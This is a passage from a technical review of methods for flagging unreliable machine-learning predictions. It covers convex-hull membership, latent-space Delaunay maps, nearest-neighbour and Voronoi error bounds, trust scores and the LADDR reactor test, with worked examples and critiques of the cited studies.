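Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, accepts the counts but questions the choice of coordinates. In the circle example, a new point is outside the hull in the plane, but it is between two training inputs if we describe each point by its angle. Bonnasse-Gahot compressed the last hidden layer of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers from 128 numbers to a few, using a second network trained to reconstruct the original 128. Four or eight numbers were enough to preserve the classifiers' accuracy, and in those coordinates the vast majority of test images were inside the hull.

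Using fewer dimensions doesn't by itself make membership a useful flag, because it raises the share of inputs inside whether or not the predictions are good. At a given number of dimensions, Bonnasse-Gahot found no obvious relationship between that share and accuracy. Images closer to the training set were more likely to get the right label, and closeness tracked accuracy better than membership did, which is more useful for checking predictions. The evidence comes from fairly simple networks on two data sets of small images.

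### Membership and error on tabular data

Tables of measurements usually have fewer variables than images, so some queries fall inside the hull and their error rate can be compared with that of queries outside it. Barbiero, Squillero and Tonda (2020), in *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning*, made this comparison for 109 public classification data sets with 2 to 3,758 variables. They repeatedly trained three kinds of classifier on nine-tenths of each data set and tested them on the rest. They measured performance by the F1 score, which penalises both missed members of a class and wrong assignments to it, and equals 1 for a perfect classifier.

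All three models scored higher on average inside the hull than outside it: 0.82 versus 0.78 for logistic regression, 0.85 versus 0.76 for a support vector machine, and 0.88 versus 0.82 for a random forest, which combines many decision trees. Hull membership was therefore somewhat related to error. But if we read the scores as rough accuracies, the random forest was right about 82% of the time outside the hull, so if we had flagged every outside query as unreliable, more than four in five flags would have been false alarms.

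Even this gap may be partly an artefact. Data sets with thousands of variables probably had few or no test inputs inside the hull, so the two averages may come from different mixtures of data sets. Barbiero and colleagues also warn that public collections may favour problems on which machine learning already works.

In one study, test performance was almost unrelated to the number of variables for logistic regression and the random forest, but it declined moderately for the support vector machine as variables were added. A data set can therefore have too many dimensions for a hull check and still suit the model.

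Distance from the hull can help here too. In a credit data set from FICO, Yousefzadeh and Mollick found 54% of the test inputs outside the hull, but their average distance from it was only 1.5% of its diameter. Flagging all of them would discard more than half of the predictions, mostly for inputs only slightly outside the hull. A distance limit could keep those predictions and still flag the farthest inputs, which were 18% of the diameter away.

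### Checking the share on held-out inputs

Before using membership as a flag, a user should measure the share of held-out inputs that fall inside the hull. The check needs no outputs and no triangulation:

1. Set aside a random sample of inputs and leave them out of the hull. With 1,000 of them, the estimated share is usually within about 3 percentage points of the true one.
2. For each, ask a linear-programming solver for non-negative weights on the training inputs that sum to one and reproduce the held-out input. If such weights exist, it is inside.
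3. Repeat the count on inputs from the model's actual use.

Barbiero and colleagues publish a short Python function for the second step. Their written equations leave out the condition that the weights are non-negative, without which almost any query would pass. The code works because SciPy's solver imposes that condition by default. The function also counts every solver failure as "outside", so it is worth checking whether the solver found the problem infeasible or stopped early.

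The third step separates two causes of a low share. In the airfoil study by Chang and colleagues, only 46% of the test inputs were inside the four-dimensional hull, but 98% of the validation inputs were, so four dimensions were clearly not too many for that amount of data. The test share was low because the test airfoils differed from the training ones, which is what a flag should detect. If the random held-out sample also has a low share, the hull is too sparse for the number of dimensions, and most flags will fall on ordinary queries.

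There is no standard cutoff for how many ordinary inputs can fall outside the map before it stops being useful. A practical limit is the number of predictions the user can check. If the user can review 10% of predictions, flagging every query outside the map is feasible when 5% of ordinary inputs fall outside, but not when 70% do.

When the held-out outputs are available, the user should also compare the error rates inside and outside. Suppose 700 of 1,000 held-out inputs are outside, with 42 bad predictions among them, and the 300 inside have 15. Flagging everything outside catches 74% of the bad predictions, but flagging 70% of the inputs at random would catch about 70%. Now suppose only 50 are outside, with 15 bad predictions, and the other 950 have 38. The rule then catches 28% of the bad predictions by flagging 5% of the inputs. This is much better than chance, but it still misses most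 of the bad predictions.

If the share of queries inside the hull is low, the user can repeat the count with a quarter and then half of the training inputs. If the share climbs quickly as inputs are added, that suggests more data would help, while little change suggests reducing the number of variables, starting with any that are redundant. Nearly redundant variables are particularly harmful because they make the hull very thin in some directions, so a little noise can put a query outside. If there are no more training inputs than variables, the hull has no volume and the membership test is useless.

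Reducing the dimensions may raise the share of queries inside the hull without making the map better. Balestriero and colleagues took the corners of a high-dimensional cube, each of which is outside the hull of the others, and reduced them to two dimensions with eight popular methods. Many of the corners then appeared to be surrounded by others. The user needs to check that the reduced variables still predict the output and that queries flagged on the new map have more errors than the rest.

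The user can also keep all the variables and replace membership with distance to the hull, for example by flagging a query only if it is farther out than 95% or 99% of held-out inputs. Yousefzadeh and Mollick found that distance from the MNIST hull separated most CIFAR-10 images from MNIST test digits, which suggests that such a rule can detect a completely different kind of input, although photographs are easy to tell from handwritten digits. The CIFAR-10 test images farthest from their own training hull in pixel space were mostly white or mostly black, so a limit on pixel distance would partly flag very bright or very dark images. In the network's features, the farthest images looked more genuinely unusual, so the choice of coordinates matters for distance as well as for membership.

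## Building the map in a learned feature space

An image has thousands of pixels, and almost every new image falls outside the convex hull of the training images. The user can instead build the map from features that a network extracts from the images. An encoder is a network, or the first part of one, that turns each input into a list of numbers called its code. If the codes are short enough, ordinary triangulation methods work in the space of codes, called the latent space.

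### The procedure

1. Train an encoder. A common choice is an autoencoder, which pairs the encoder with a decoder that rebuilds the input from its code. Training reduces the difference between each input and its reconstruction.
2. Encode every training input, rescale the codes, and keep the recorded output with each one.
3. Encode the query and find the Delaunay simplex that contains its code. If the code is outside the hull of the training codes, project it onto the hull.
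4. Compare the Delaunay interpolant with the prediction of the layers that take the code as their input.

Chang and colleagues describe the model as an encoder R followed by prediction layers g, so the prediction for an image y is g(R(y)). Comparing the prediction with the map's interpolant checks only g, because an error in R affects both.

For a network that was trained in one piece, the user has to choose where R ends and g begins. Comparing the network's prediction with the Delaunay interpolant is informative only if g contains at least one nonlinear layer. If R ends at the last hidden layer of a regression network, g is usually linear, so the network's output at the query is exactly the weighted average of its outputs at the corners. The Delaunay interpolant is the same weighted average of the recorded outputs. The two can therefore differ by no more than the network's largest training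 error at those corners, however wrong the prediction is.

Rescaling the codes matters for the same reason as rescaling ordinary input variables, but it doesn't correct more complicated distortions that the encoder introduces. Retraining the encoder changes all the codes, so the user has to rebuild the map.

A query can also lie inside the hull of the original inputs but outside the hull of their codes. *Improved uncertainty quantification for neural networks with Bayesian last layer* (2023) points out that this can happen even with a single input variable, for a query between two training inputs. Suppose the training inputs are −1, 0 and 1, and the features are x and x². The training features are (−1, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). A query at 0.5 has features (0.5, 0.25). This point is below the edge from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so it is outside the hull. The paper defends treating such a query as extrapolation,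 because a model with nonlinear features can behave arbitrarily between data points. But a query close to the feature hull may still get a trustworthy prediction, so the paper replaces the hull with a softer boundary whose level the user can set.

### Choosing the number of dimensions for the airfoil images

Chang and colleagues tested this procedure in full on images of airfoils, the cross-sections of wings. Pixels were 0 for the airfoil and 1 for the air around it. The shapes came from a University of Illinois database of about 1,600 airfoils. The study used 5,553 images for training, 616 for validation and 668 for testing.

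They trained autoencoders with codes of two, four, six and eight numbers. For each code length, they fitted the Delaunay interpolant, a thin-plate spline, a Gaussian process and a ReLU network to the codes. They also computed the error estimate described earlier, which replaces the unknown curvature limit with one calculated from the corner outputs.

With two numbers per code, validation images with higher Delaunay estimates tended to have smaller true errors. The errors were roughly three times as large as with longer codes, and they didn't fall as the training set grew. Chang and colleagues infer that two numbers can't represent all the important features of an airfoil. Images with different lift-to-drag ratios then get nearly the same code, and the differences between their ratios look like noise. This explains why more data didn't help, but not why the estimates were reversed, since noise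 would normally make them uninformative.

With codes of four, six or eight numbers, the estimates generally rose and fell with the true errors, although they were often about ten times too high. They became looser as the codes got longer. Chang and colleagues chose four numbers because that was the shortest code for which the estimates appeared to hold, and no validation error exceeded its estimate at that length. A map can therefore help researchers choose an encoder before they use the map to flag predictions.

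### Results on the test images

With four numbers per code, 98% of the validation images but only 46% of the test images fell inside the hull. The relative error rose from the order of 0.01 to about 0.2. The table compares the average errors for the test images with the average error estimates. The Gaussian process's error estimate is two standard deviations of its uncertainty, and the network provides no estimate.

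| Model | Error, all test images | Error, inside the hull | Estimate, all test images | Estimate, inside the hull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delaunay interpolant | 0.21 | 0.20 | 20.04 | 20.77 |
| Gaussian process | 17.38 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Thin-plate spline | 0.23 | 0.18 | 12.87 | 6.08 |
| Network of rectified linear units | 0.21 | 0.19 | none | none |

The network's error was almost the same inside the hull as overall. The 54% of images outside the hull accounted for about 58% of the total error, so flagging them would have been hardly better than flagging images at random. Predictions for images inside the hull were also unreliable, with errors far above those in the validation set.

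Hull membership was much more useful as a warning about the test set as a whole. If 2% of ordinary queries fall outside the hull, only about one batch of 100 in 30,000 would have ten or more outside. A user could have noticed the change from the first hundred test images, without knowing any of their lift-to-drag ratios. Chang and colleagues conclude that being outside the hull is both a warning of a change in the data and a significant indicator of expected error. The study supports the first claim well but gives little support to the second for individual predictions by the network.

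The Delaunay estimate didn't separate the two groups of images either. From the rounded averages in the table, it was about 19 outside the hull and 21 inside. The thin-plate spline's estimate, which depends on distance to the training codes, was about three times as high outside as inside.

The average Delaunay estimate was nearly 100 times the average error, but individual errors regularly exceeded their estimates. Some very large estimates must account for the high average. For images with an estimate near zero, the error was up to about 0.2 higher than the estimate. Adding 0.2 to every estimate brought them back into line with the errors, and Chang and colleagues take this 0.2 as a measure of the error that the encoder introduced. They could work out the correction only because they knew the true outputs for the test images, which a checker in service would not have.

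They also encoded the test images with six and eight numbers, and every image fell far outside the hull. They attribute this to a change in the data that the extra dimensions made more visible. The result also suggests that the four-number code had discarded some of the differences between the test and training images, so the shortest code that works on familiar images may be a poor choice for detecting unfamiliar ones. A longer code would have flagged all the test images, but also more of the validation images, since the share of those outside the hull also rose sharply with code length.

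One possible reason for the gap between the validation and test results is that the data set has about four images of each airfoil. If the validation images showed the same airfoils as the training images at different angles, they would be easy to encode and predict, while airfoils absent from the training set would be harder. A user with several images of each object should keep all images of the same object in one set, whether training, validation or test, before measuring how well the map works.

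### When the encoder makes an unfamiliar image look familiar

To find out why the estimates failed, Chang and colleagues took individual test images and compared each one with the decoder's reconstruction and with the training images (at most five) at the corners of its simplex.

The most revealing case was the image with the largest error among those inside the hull whose errors exceeded their estimates. Its reconstruction looked almost nothing like the original but closely matched the images at the simplex's five corners. The encoder had given an unfamiliar airfoil the code of a familiar one. The estimate was low because the simplex was a reasonable guide to the airfoil in the reconstruction, but the query showed a different airfoil.

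An image outside the hull, which the hull check flagged, had a different kind of reconstruction error. The wing's shape was roughly right, but it was tilted at the wrong angle and had a distortion at the top right that appeared in none of the training images. Even a test image with a small prediction error was reconstructed imperfectly, with about the right angle but a visibly changed shape. The reconstructions of the two validation examples, one inside the hull and one outside, were accurate.

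The same failure can occur with two input variables. Suppose the training inputs are (0, 0), (0.1, 0), (0.2, 0) and so on up to (1, 0), and the true function is x² + y². The second variable never changes, so an encoder that keeps only the first can reconstruct every training input perfectly. The query (0.55, 3) gets the code 0.55, halfway between two training codes. Interpolation gives 0.305 with an error bound of 0.0025, but the true value is about 9.3. The map doesn't flag this query, but the reconstruction error does, because decoding the query's code gives (0.55, 0), which is 3 units away from the query.

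We can add the reconstruction error to the interpolation bound. Let E be the bound in latent space, for the function that gives the true output of each decoded code. Let L be the Lipschitz constant of the true function of the original inputs. Let e be the distance between the query and its reconstruction, and let c be the largest such distance among the corner inputs. Then:

interpolant's error ≤ E + L(e + c)

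Replacing the corner inputs with their reconstructions changes the averaged output by at most Lc. Interpolating between the reconstructions adds an error of at most E, and going from the query's reconstruction back to the query adds at most Le. In the example, c is 0, e is 3 and the slope between the reconstruction and the query is at most 6, so the bound is about 18, compared with an actual error of about 9.

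Nobody is likely to know L for images, where changing a few pixels on the edge of an airfoil might matter much more than changing many pixels elsewhere. A user can still flag a query if its reconstruction error is unusually large compared with those of held-out images. This will cause some false alarms. If the true function in the example were x² alone, the encoder would have discarded nothing relevant, and the prediction would be accurate despite the poor reconstruction.

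Looking at the corner images also helps. If the reconstruction matches the query but the corner images look different from both, the encoder has probably worked and the training data are sparse there. If the reconstruction matches the corner images but not the query, the problem is more likely to be the encoder. Most classifiers have no decoder, so unless users train one separately, they can only compare the query with the corner images.

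Chang and colleagues made these comparisons by eye on a handful of images, some chosen for their extreme errors. The examples show how the estimates failed, but not how reliably a large reconstruction error predicts a large prediction error. This would be straightforward to measure on a few hundred images with known outputs.

### Combining the hull with decision boundaries

*An Ambiguity Measure for Recognizing the Unknowns in Deep Learning* (Yousefzadeh, 2023) proposes a measure for classifiers that uses distances in the network's last hidden layer. It puts a separate convex hull around each class's training inputs, without needing a triangulation, and calculates a query's distances to the hulls and to the decision boundaries with other classes.

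A query is ambiguous if it lies far from the hull of its predicted class and close to a boundary, because it then resembles none of the class's training inputs and a small change would alter its label. Queries inside the hull and far from any boundary are unambiguous.

The last layer is linear, so the boundary between two classes is flat. If no third class's region lies between a query and that boundary, the query's distance to the boundary is the gap between the two classes' scores divided by the length of the difference between their weight vectors. This distance is close to what the network's confidence already measures, and both can be large for queries far from the training data. The distance to the hull would flag those queries.

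Yousefzadeh first reduces the number of features with a singular value decomposition of the last layer's weights, which separates the directions that affect the class scores from those that don't. For a large image classifier trained on ImageNet, this reduces 1,536 features to 1,000. Projecting a query onto a hull in that space takes about 100 milliseconds on a graphics processor, and projecting it onto a boundary takes about 50.

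On CIFAR-10, assigning each test image to the class with the nearest hull gave an accuracy of 94.40%, compared with 94.37% for the network's own scores. The hulls therefore contain about as much information about the correct class as the scores do. However, the two methods may be wrong about mostly the same images, so this result isn't evidence that distance to the hull detects mistakes.

Yousefzadeh reports that the full measure detects "a considerable portion" of a model's mistakes on ordinary test images, as well as adversarial inputs and inputs from other sources. A user would also need to know how many correct predictions it flags. The paper is a preprint marked as work in progress, and it still contains a drafting note that the next passage, about which classes can share a boundary, is wrong. Its results are therefore best treated as preliminary.

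The reduction to 1,000 features can also make an unfamiliar image look familiar. The 536 discarded directions don't affect the classification of any image, but such an image may differ from the training images mainly in those directions.

### The objection to feature-based detection

Li and colleagues object more broadly that a feature-based detector measures whether a query's features are far from those of the training inputs, while the user wants to know whether the query comes from a different source than the training data. The two can differ. In their dog test, described earlier, the network's features didn't separate the dogs from the cats. A triangulation of such features could place a dog in a small simplex whose corners are all cats, so every corner would agree with the wrong label.

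To estimate how much of this error is unavoidable, they tested four image networks trained on ImageNet. For each network, they trained a linear classifier to separate the features of ordinary images from those of unfamiliar ones, using examples of both. A real detector can't be trained this way, because nobody knows in advance which unfamiliar inputs it will receive. Even with this advantage, the classifiers couldn't fully separate the harder sets of unfamiliar images.

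Li and colleagues treat the remaining error as a limit on every feature-based method, which seems too strong. If the training features formed a ring and the unfamiliar ones lay in the middle, no linear classifier could separate them well, but rejecting inputs that fall in large Delaunay simplices could. Their result is still good evidence that the features of training and unfamiliar inputs often overlap.

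A second problem is that most features are irrelevant to detecting any particular kind of unfamiliar image. Li and colleagues used a standard detector that measures the distance from a query's features to each class's average, adjusted for how much the features vary. They kept only the 32, 64, 128 or 256 combinations of features that worked best for a given set of unfamiliar images. This raised the detector's score by more than 0.1 on average, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1.

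The combinations that worked best for one set of unfamiliar images didn't work for others. For one network, the 32 that helped most with a set of new object classes made the detector worse at recognising photographs of textures and of plants and animals. This is a serious problem for region maps because they need a short code, and the user has to choose which differences to keep in it before knowing what the unfamiliar inputs will look like.

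The objection is weaker when the user only wants to know whether the prediction is right. Suppose a cat classifier trained on photographs receives a drawing of a cat, and the drawing's features fall among those of photographed cats. A detector of unfamiliar inputs should flag the drawing, but a detector of wrong predictions should not, because the label is correct. If a dog's features also fall among them and the network labels it a cat, both detectors should flag it. A map of the features can't distinguish the drawing from the dog, because both are close to training inputs that all have the predicted label.

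## Replacing triangles with nearest neighbours and Voronoi cells

A simpler check needs no triangulation and uses only the training inputs nearest the query. Standard software finds them quickly, even in large data sets with many variables. Every query has a nearest training input, so the check gives a score everywhere, including outside the convex hull.

The distance to the nearest training input alone doesn't show whether the training inputs surround the query. In the four-point example, with A = (0, 0), B = (1, 0), C = (0, 1) and D = (1.2, 1.2), the queries (0.5, 0.5) and (−0.5, −0.5) are both 0.71 from their nearest training inputs. But (0.5, 0.5) lies halfway between B and C, while (−0.5, −0.5) has all the training inputs on one side. If the true function is x + y, averaging the outputs at B and C gives the right value at (0.5, 0.5). At (−0.5, −0.5) the true value is −1, but no average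 of the training outputs can be below 0.

Distance to the nearest training input works better than simplex size for queries at the edge of a gap. In the earlier example with two clusters, a distance check would accept the query (0.01, 0.45), which limits on simplex size flagged.

### The nearest-neighbour bound

Novello, Gauchy and colleagues, in *Towards instance-dependent approximation guarantees for Lipschitz approximators, application to Scientific ML*, a set of slides on surrogate models, bound a model's error using the nearest training input. Let L_f be the Lipschitz constant of the true function and L_m that of the model. Between the nearest training input and a query at distance d, the true function changes by at most L_f × d and the model by at most L_m × d. In the worst case they move in opposite directions, so:

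model's error at the query ≤ model's error at the nearest training input + (L_f + L_m) × d

The user can calculate the error at the training input because its true output is on record.

In the four-point example, the slope of x² + y² within the hull peaks at 3.39 at D, so L_f is 3.39 there. If the model has a Lipschitz constant of 2 and is wrong by 0.02 at A, the error bound at the query (0.25, 0.25), which is 0.354 from A, is 0.02 + 5.39 × 0.354, or about 1.93. If the model predicts 0.1 at the query, its actual error is 0.025.

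Novello and colleagues also give a tighter version, which compares the model's prediction at the query with the output recorded at the training input. The true value at the query can differ from that output by at most L_f × d, so:

model's error at the query ≤ |prediction − recorded output| + L_f × d

In the example, this gives 0.1 + 1.2 = 1.3. The bound no longer uses the model's own constant, so it also works for models whose output jumps, such as decision trees. It holds for every training input, not just the nearest, so a fast search that sometimes returns the second-nearest input still gives a valid bound, though perhaps a looser one.

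By the same reasoning, the model's error is at least |prediction − recorded output| − L_f × d, so a large enough difference proves that the model is wrong. Comparing the prediction with the Delaunay interpolant can often prove this when comparing it with the nearest neighbour's output can't. In triangle ABC shrunk tenfold, comparing a prediction of 0.1 with the interpolant showed that the model was wrong by at least 0.08875. The nearest training input is 0.035 away, so L_f × d is 0.12, and going by the nearest neighbour alone, the model's error could be anything from 0 to 0.22.

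The interpolant has the advantage because the effects of the slope cancel across its corners. Its error bound falls with the square of the spacing between training inputs, whereas the nearest-neighbour bound, L_f × d, falls only in proportion to the spacing. Halving the spacing takes about four times as much data with two variables and 1,024 times as much with ten. But the nearest-neighbour bound needs only a limit on the slope, so it also applies to functions with kinks, where the gradient jumps and the interpolation bounds fail.

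### Bounding the error over a whole Voronoi cell

Every point in a Voronoi cell has the same nearest training input. If we replace d in the first bound with the cell's radius, the distance from that training input to the farthest point of the cell, the bound covers every query in the cell. The user can calculate this bound once per cell and store it. Checking a query then only requires finding its nearest training input and looking up the stored bound.

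Cells at the edge of the data extend to infinity, so the user has to set limits on the input space. If both variables in the four-point example run from 0 to 1.2, A's cell is a square with sides of 0.5 and a radius of 0.71. The bound for the cell is 3.83, about twice the 1.93 calculated for (0.25, 0.25), because it must also cover the far corner of the square.

Calculating the exact radii takes a lot of computation, about as much as building the full triangulation, because it requires finding all the cells' corners. The farthest point of a cell is always one of its corners, and away from the limits of the input space these corners are the centres of the balls circumscribed around the Delaunay simplices.

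Novello and colleagues tested the method on Lipschitz networks, which are trained so that their output can't change faster than a chosen rate. They compared the largest bound over all the cells with the model's worst error, estimated from a dense sample of queries. With 10,000 training inputs and two variables, the bound was 0.098 for the function sin(x) × sin(y), against an estimated worst error of 0.087. For a more irregular function, the bound was 0.53 and the estimated error 0.42. The bounds are tight because, with so many points in the plane, there is little distance between a query and its nearest training input.

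The results were much worse for a simulation of heat spreading across a square plate. The network predicted the final temperature from six inputs: the temperatures of the four edges and the two coordinates of a point on the plate. With 20,000 training inputs, the calculation took about 3,000 seconds and gave an error bound of 1.87, while the estimated worst error was 0.17. The edge temperatures were all between 0 and 1, so the plate's final temperature is too. Any prediction in that range is therefore wrong by at most 1, which is already a tighter bound than 1.87.

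### A cheaper search

The simulation produced 5.12 million points, far too many for a Voronoi diagram in six dimensions. Novello and colleagues therefore tried a search that divides the input space into boxes:

1. Evaluate the model at the centre of each box and find a nearby training input.
2. Use the tighter bound to limit the model's error at the centre.
3. Add (L_f + L_m) times the distance from the centre to a corner of the box, so that the result covers the whole box.
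4. Split the boxes with the highest bounds and repeat.

In the four-point example, A's cell is a box centred at (0.25, 0.25). The error at the centre is at most 1.3, and extending the bound to the corners adds 1.91, for a total of 3.21. This is already lower than the Voronoi bound of 3.83, and splitting the box into four would halve the added amount.

The user can stop the search at any time and still have a valid bound for the whole input space. The method also shows where the bound is highest, which helps the user decide where to run more simulations. Novello and colleagues tried it on a model of aircraft braking distance too, and considered the bound close enough to the worst error in the training data to be useful.

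### Finding the true function's constant

All these bounds depend on L_f, which is rarely known for a simulation or experiment. Novello and colleagues suggest deriving it from the physics of the problem or assuming a form for the true function, such as a polynomial, that allows L_f to be calculated.

They also suggest estimating the constant from the steepest slope between each training input and its nearest neighbours. If the recorded outputs are exact, this estimate can never be too high, but it can easily be too low. In the four-point example, the earlier estimate of 1.70 is only half the true constant. Noise can make the estimate too high. If two training inputs are 0.001 apart and their outputs are wrong by 0.05 in opposite directions, the noise alone can produce a slope of 100.

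Ataei, Dhiman and Khojasteh (2025), in *Worst-Case Distance-Aware Error Bounds for Neural Networks*, measured what happens when the constant is too low. They trained a network on noisy values of 10 cos(x) and counted the test points where the true value fell outside the error bound. With their full estimate of the constant, 1.5% of the test points did, which they attribute to the noise. With half the estimate the rate was 6.6%, and with a tenth it was 44.5%. The network's accuracy hardly changed, so checking accuracy alone wouldn't have revealed that the bounds were failing.

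### Networks designed for distance-based bounds

Ataei and colleagues start from a simple version of the nearest-neighbour bound. They assume that the model and the true function share a constant L and that each recorded output is wrong by at most ε, which gives a bound of 2L × d + ε. The bound leaves out the model's error at the training input, so it holds only if the model reproduces the recorded output exactly.

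They then designed K-DAREK, a network that allows a more detailed bound. Each input variable passes through its own small network, and sums of the outputs form a few features. Splines, which are smooth curves made of polynomial pieces joined at points called knots, turn these features into the prediction. The knots come from selected training inputs, where the network's error is known.

During training, the program keeps the small networks' Lipschitz constants below a set limit by scaling down any weight matrix that could amplify its input too much. When Ataei and colleagues removed this step in a test on 10 cos(x), the average error bound rose from about 10 to about 2,400, although the network was almost as accurate as before.

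The error bound for a query combines the known errors at nearby knots, a limit on how far the true function can bend between knots, and the query's distance from the knots. The bound measures that distance separately for each variable. Suppose the knots come from training inputs at (0, 0) and (1, 1). The query (0, 1) matches a knot in each variable, so the distance part of the bound is zero, even though the query is 1 away from both training inputs. The spline part of the bound may still account for some of that distance.

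This may help explain why the bound doesn't always grow with distance. In a test of locating faces in photographs using two image features, the bound grew in the direction away from the nearest reference point for only 73% of the test images. With 100 features, it did so for about 95%.

The guarantee also assumes that the true function's constant divides evenly between the parts of the network, which it may not. In a test on 10 cos(x) with 50 training inputs, K-DAREK's bound had a violation rate of 0.27%, compared with 8.48% for DAREK, an earlier design made entirely of splines. Adding knots beyond the ends of the data reduced the rates to 0% and 1.38%. A true worst-case bound would have no violations, so at least one of the assumptions must have been false.

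K-DAREK had no violations in a test on cos(x) with 1,000 training inputs, but its average error bound was 2.07. Since cos(x) only ranges from −1 to 1, a bound that large can't help decide which predictions to flag. In the same test, a Gaussian process had an average bound of only 0.02, but 36% of the test points were violations.

The same trade-off makes the results on real data hard to judge. On six data sets with 3 to 11 variables, on subjects such as concrete strength and wine quality, K-DAREK had no violations on five and a violation rate of 0.75% on the sixth. But Ataei and colleagues acknowledge that a wide enough bound never fails, and they don't report the widths for these data sets.

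They also tested a gap in the data by removing all the training inputs between −3 and 3, where the true function had a bump 10 units high at x = 0. Across five versions of the function, K-DAREK had no violations in the gap, with average bounds between 7 and 37. Two methods that estimate uncertainty from a network's learned features had violation rates of 54% to 98%, so a user who relied on them would have accepted many bad predictions.

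The Gaussian process did well here, with no violations in four of the five versions and a violation rate of 7.5% in the fifth. In the four versions without violations, its bounds were 12 to 16 times narrower than K-DAREK's. But the bump was about 3.2 units high at the edges of the gap, so a smooth model could have inferred part of its shape. A narrower bump, hidden entirely within the gap, would have been a harder test.

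### Comparing distances to each class

Other methods give a score without any guarantee, so they don't need a Lipschitz constant. The trust score, which Jiang, Kim and colleagues, in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, introduced in 2018, compares a query's distances to the training inputs of different classes:

trust score = distance to the nearest other class / distance to the predicted class

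Before measuring the distances, the method discards a chosen fraction of each class's training inputs, starting with those in the sparsest areas. This keeps a single outlying or mislabelled input from making a distant class look close.

Suppose A belongs to one class and the other three training inputs to another. The query (0.25, 0.25) is 0.35 from A and 0.79 from B and C. The trust score is 2.2 if the classifier assigns the query to A's class and 0.45 if it assigns it to the other class. The lower score suggests that the prediction needs checking. The Delaunay vote described earlier was tied at this query.

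Jiang and colleagues prove that, if the classes are separated well enough, a classifier with a high trust score probably agrees with the best possible classifier, and one with a low score probably disagrees. A high score doesn't guarantee a correct label, because even the best possible classifier makes mistakes where classes overlap. In their experiments, the trust score identified correct predictions better than the classifier's own confidence when the data had a small or moderate number of features. It was less successful with many features, and the results depended on which features they used to measure distance.

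The trust score can also be high for a query far from all the training data. With one class at 0 and another at 100, a query at −50 is well outside the data, but its trust score for the class at 0 is 3, the same as for a query at 25, which is between the classes.

For deep networks, Jiang and colleagues found that distances between features from later layers generally worked better than distances between raw inputs. They compare their method with deep k-nearest neighbours, which Papernot and McDaniel developed in 2018 and which uses the features inside the network to find a query's nearest training inputs. Jiang and colleagues report that deep k-nearest neighbours improved both the network's resistance to adversarial examples and its estimates of uncertainty. Both methods can still fail when the network gives an unfamiliar image the features of a familiar one, as in the earlier test with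 cats and dogs.

### Combining remoteness with local disagreement

Shahbazi and Asudeh (2022), in *Reliability Evaluation of Individual Predictions*, score a query on how far it is from the training data and how much the outputs around it vary. They measure how far it is by the distance to the k-th nearest training input, usually the tenth. A single stray training input next to the query affects this distance much less than it affects the distance to the nearest input.

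What counts as far depends on the data set, so the query's distance to its kth-nearest training input is compared with the same distance for every training input. In an example with ten training inputs and k = 2, the query's distance is 0.286. This is greater than the corresponding distance for nine of the ten training inputs, so the query's rank is 0.9.

To turn the rank into a score, the user estimates what fraction of the training inputs are outliers and how uncertain that estimate is. If the estimate is 20% with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, outliers should start at a rank of about 0.8. A rank of 0.9 is one standard deviation above that, so the remoteness score is 0.84, the probability that a normally distributed value is less than one standard deviation above the mean.

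Ranking limits the scores of very remote queries. The default settings assume that 10% of the training inputs are outliers, again give or take 10 percentage points, so even a query with the highest possible rank of 1 scores only 0.84. A query just beyond the most isolated training input gets the same score as one a thousand times farther away, so it is worth keeping the distance as well as the score.

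For classifiers with two classes, they measure local disagreement by the entropy of the neighbours' labels, which is 0 if all the labels agree and 1 if they are evenly split. For regression, they use the spread of the neighbours' outputs and rank it against the training data in the same way as distance. They then combine the two scores:

- strong distrust = remoteness × disagreement
- weak distrust = remoteness + disagreement − remoteness × disagreement

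If eight of a query's ten neighbours belong to one class and two to the other, the disagreement score is 0.72. If the query also has a remoteness score of 0.84, its strong distrust is 0.61 and its weak distrust is 0.96. Strong distrust is high only when both scores are high, while weak distrust is high when either is. If all ten neighbours had the same label, strong distrust would be 0, but weak distrust would only fall to 0.84.

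The formulas treat the scores as independent probabilities, which is doubtful. In a sparse area, the ten nearest neighbours are spread over a wider region, so they are more likely to include different classes. The results are more useful for ranking queries than as probabilities that a prediction is wrong.

Shahbazi and Asudeh tested the measures on artificial data and seven real data sets, including house prices, credit defaults, text and handwritten digits. Models generally made more errors on queries with higher distrust. In one artificial example, the classifier's F1 score was close to zero for queries with strong distrust between 0.5 and 0.6. For several of the real data sets, they moved outliers from the training data to the test data. This gave them enough remote queries to study, but it probably made remoteness look more useful than it would be in practice.

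The method took less than a second to prepare 100,000 training inputs, and its time per query hardly changed as the data set grew. Shahbazi and Asudeh also train separate models to estimate the distances and entropies, so that the checker can run without the training data. This could help when the training data are private, but those models may be unreliable for queries unlike the ones used to train them.

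### LADDR and the reactor test

In *Dynamic Model Agnostic Reliability Evaluation of Machine-Learning Models*, an Idaho National Laboratory report, Chen, Dinh and Bao (2023) propose a score called LADDR for models that help operate nuclear reactors. The score is 1 at a training input and decays exponentially with distance from it. For each variable, the user chooses the distance at which the score falls to 0.2.

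The exponential decay makes the score easier to read, but it doesn't change which queries get flagged if the score depends only on the distance to the nearest training input. Flagging every query with a score below 0.5 is then the same as flagging every query whose nearest training input is farther away than 43% of the chosen distance.

LADDR can also treat the output as an extra variable. A prediction then scores well only if a training example has both similar inputs and a similar output. This resembles the tighter nearest-neighbour bound, which grows with the distance to a training input and with the difference between that input's output and the prediction.

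Chen and colleagues tested the method on simulations of a reactor in which one of two coolant pumps slows down. A neural network predicted the peak temperature at the centre of the fuel from the coolant flow and the temperature above the core. They counted a prediction as good if it was within 10°C of the simulated value, and flagged predictions with a score below 0.5. In the familiar simulations, the pump kept at least 51.6% of its normal speed. In the unfamiliar ones, which they kept out of the training data, it slowed to between 0% and 38.7%. The first two rows of the table below are calculated from the reported counts.

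| | Familiar simulations | Unfamiliar simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Bad predictions before flagging | 24% | 27% |
| Predictions flagged | 26% | 50% |
| Bad predictions among those accepted | 4.4% | 5.5% |
| Good predictions flagged | 6.3% | 35.5% |

LADDR caught nearly 90% of the bad predictions in both sets. It flagged about twice as many predictions in the unfamiliar simulations as in the familiar ones, although the network was almost as accurate there. Just over half of the flags in the unfamiliar simulations were false alarms, compared with about a fifth in the familiar ones.

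Much of LADDR's success may have come from comparing outputs rather than inputs. When Chen and colleagues adjusted the method to accept fewer bad predictions or to flag fewer good ones, the best distances for the two inputs stayed the same, and only the best distance for the output, fuel temperature, changed. Testing the method with the inputs alone would show how much the distance between inputs contributes.

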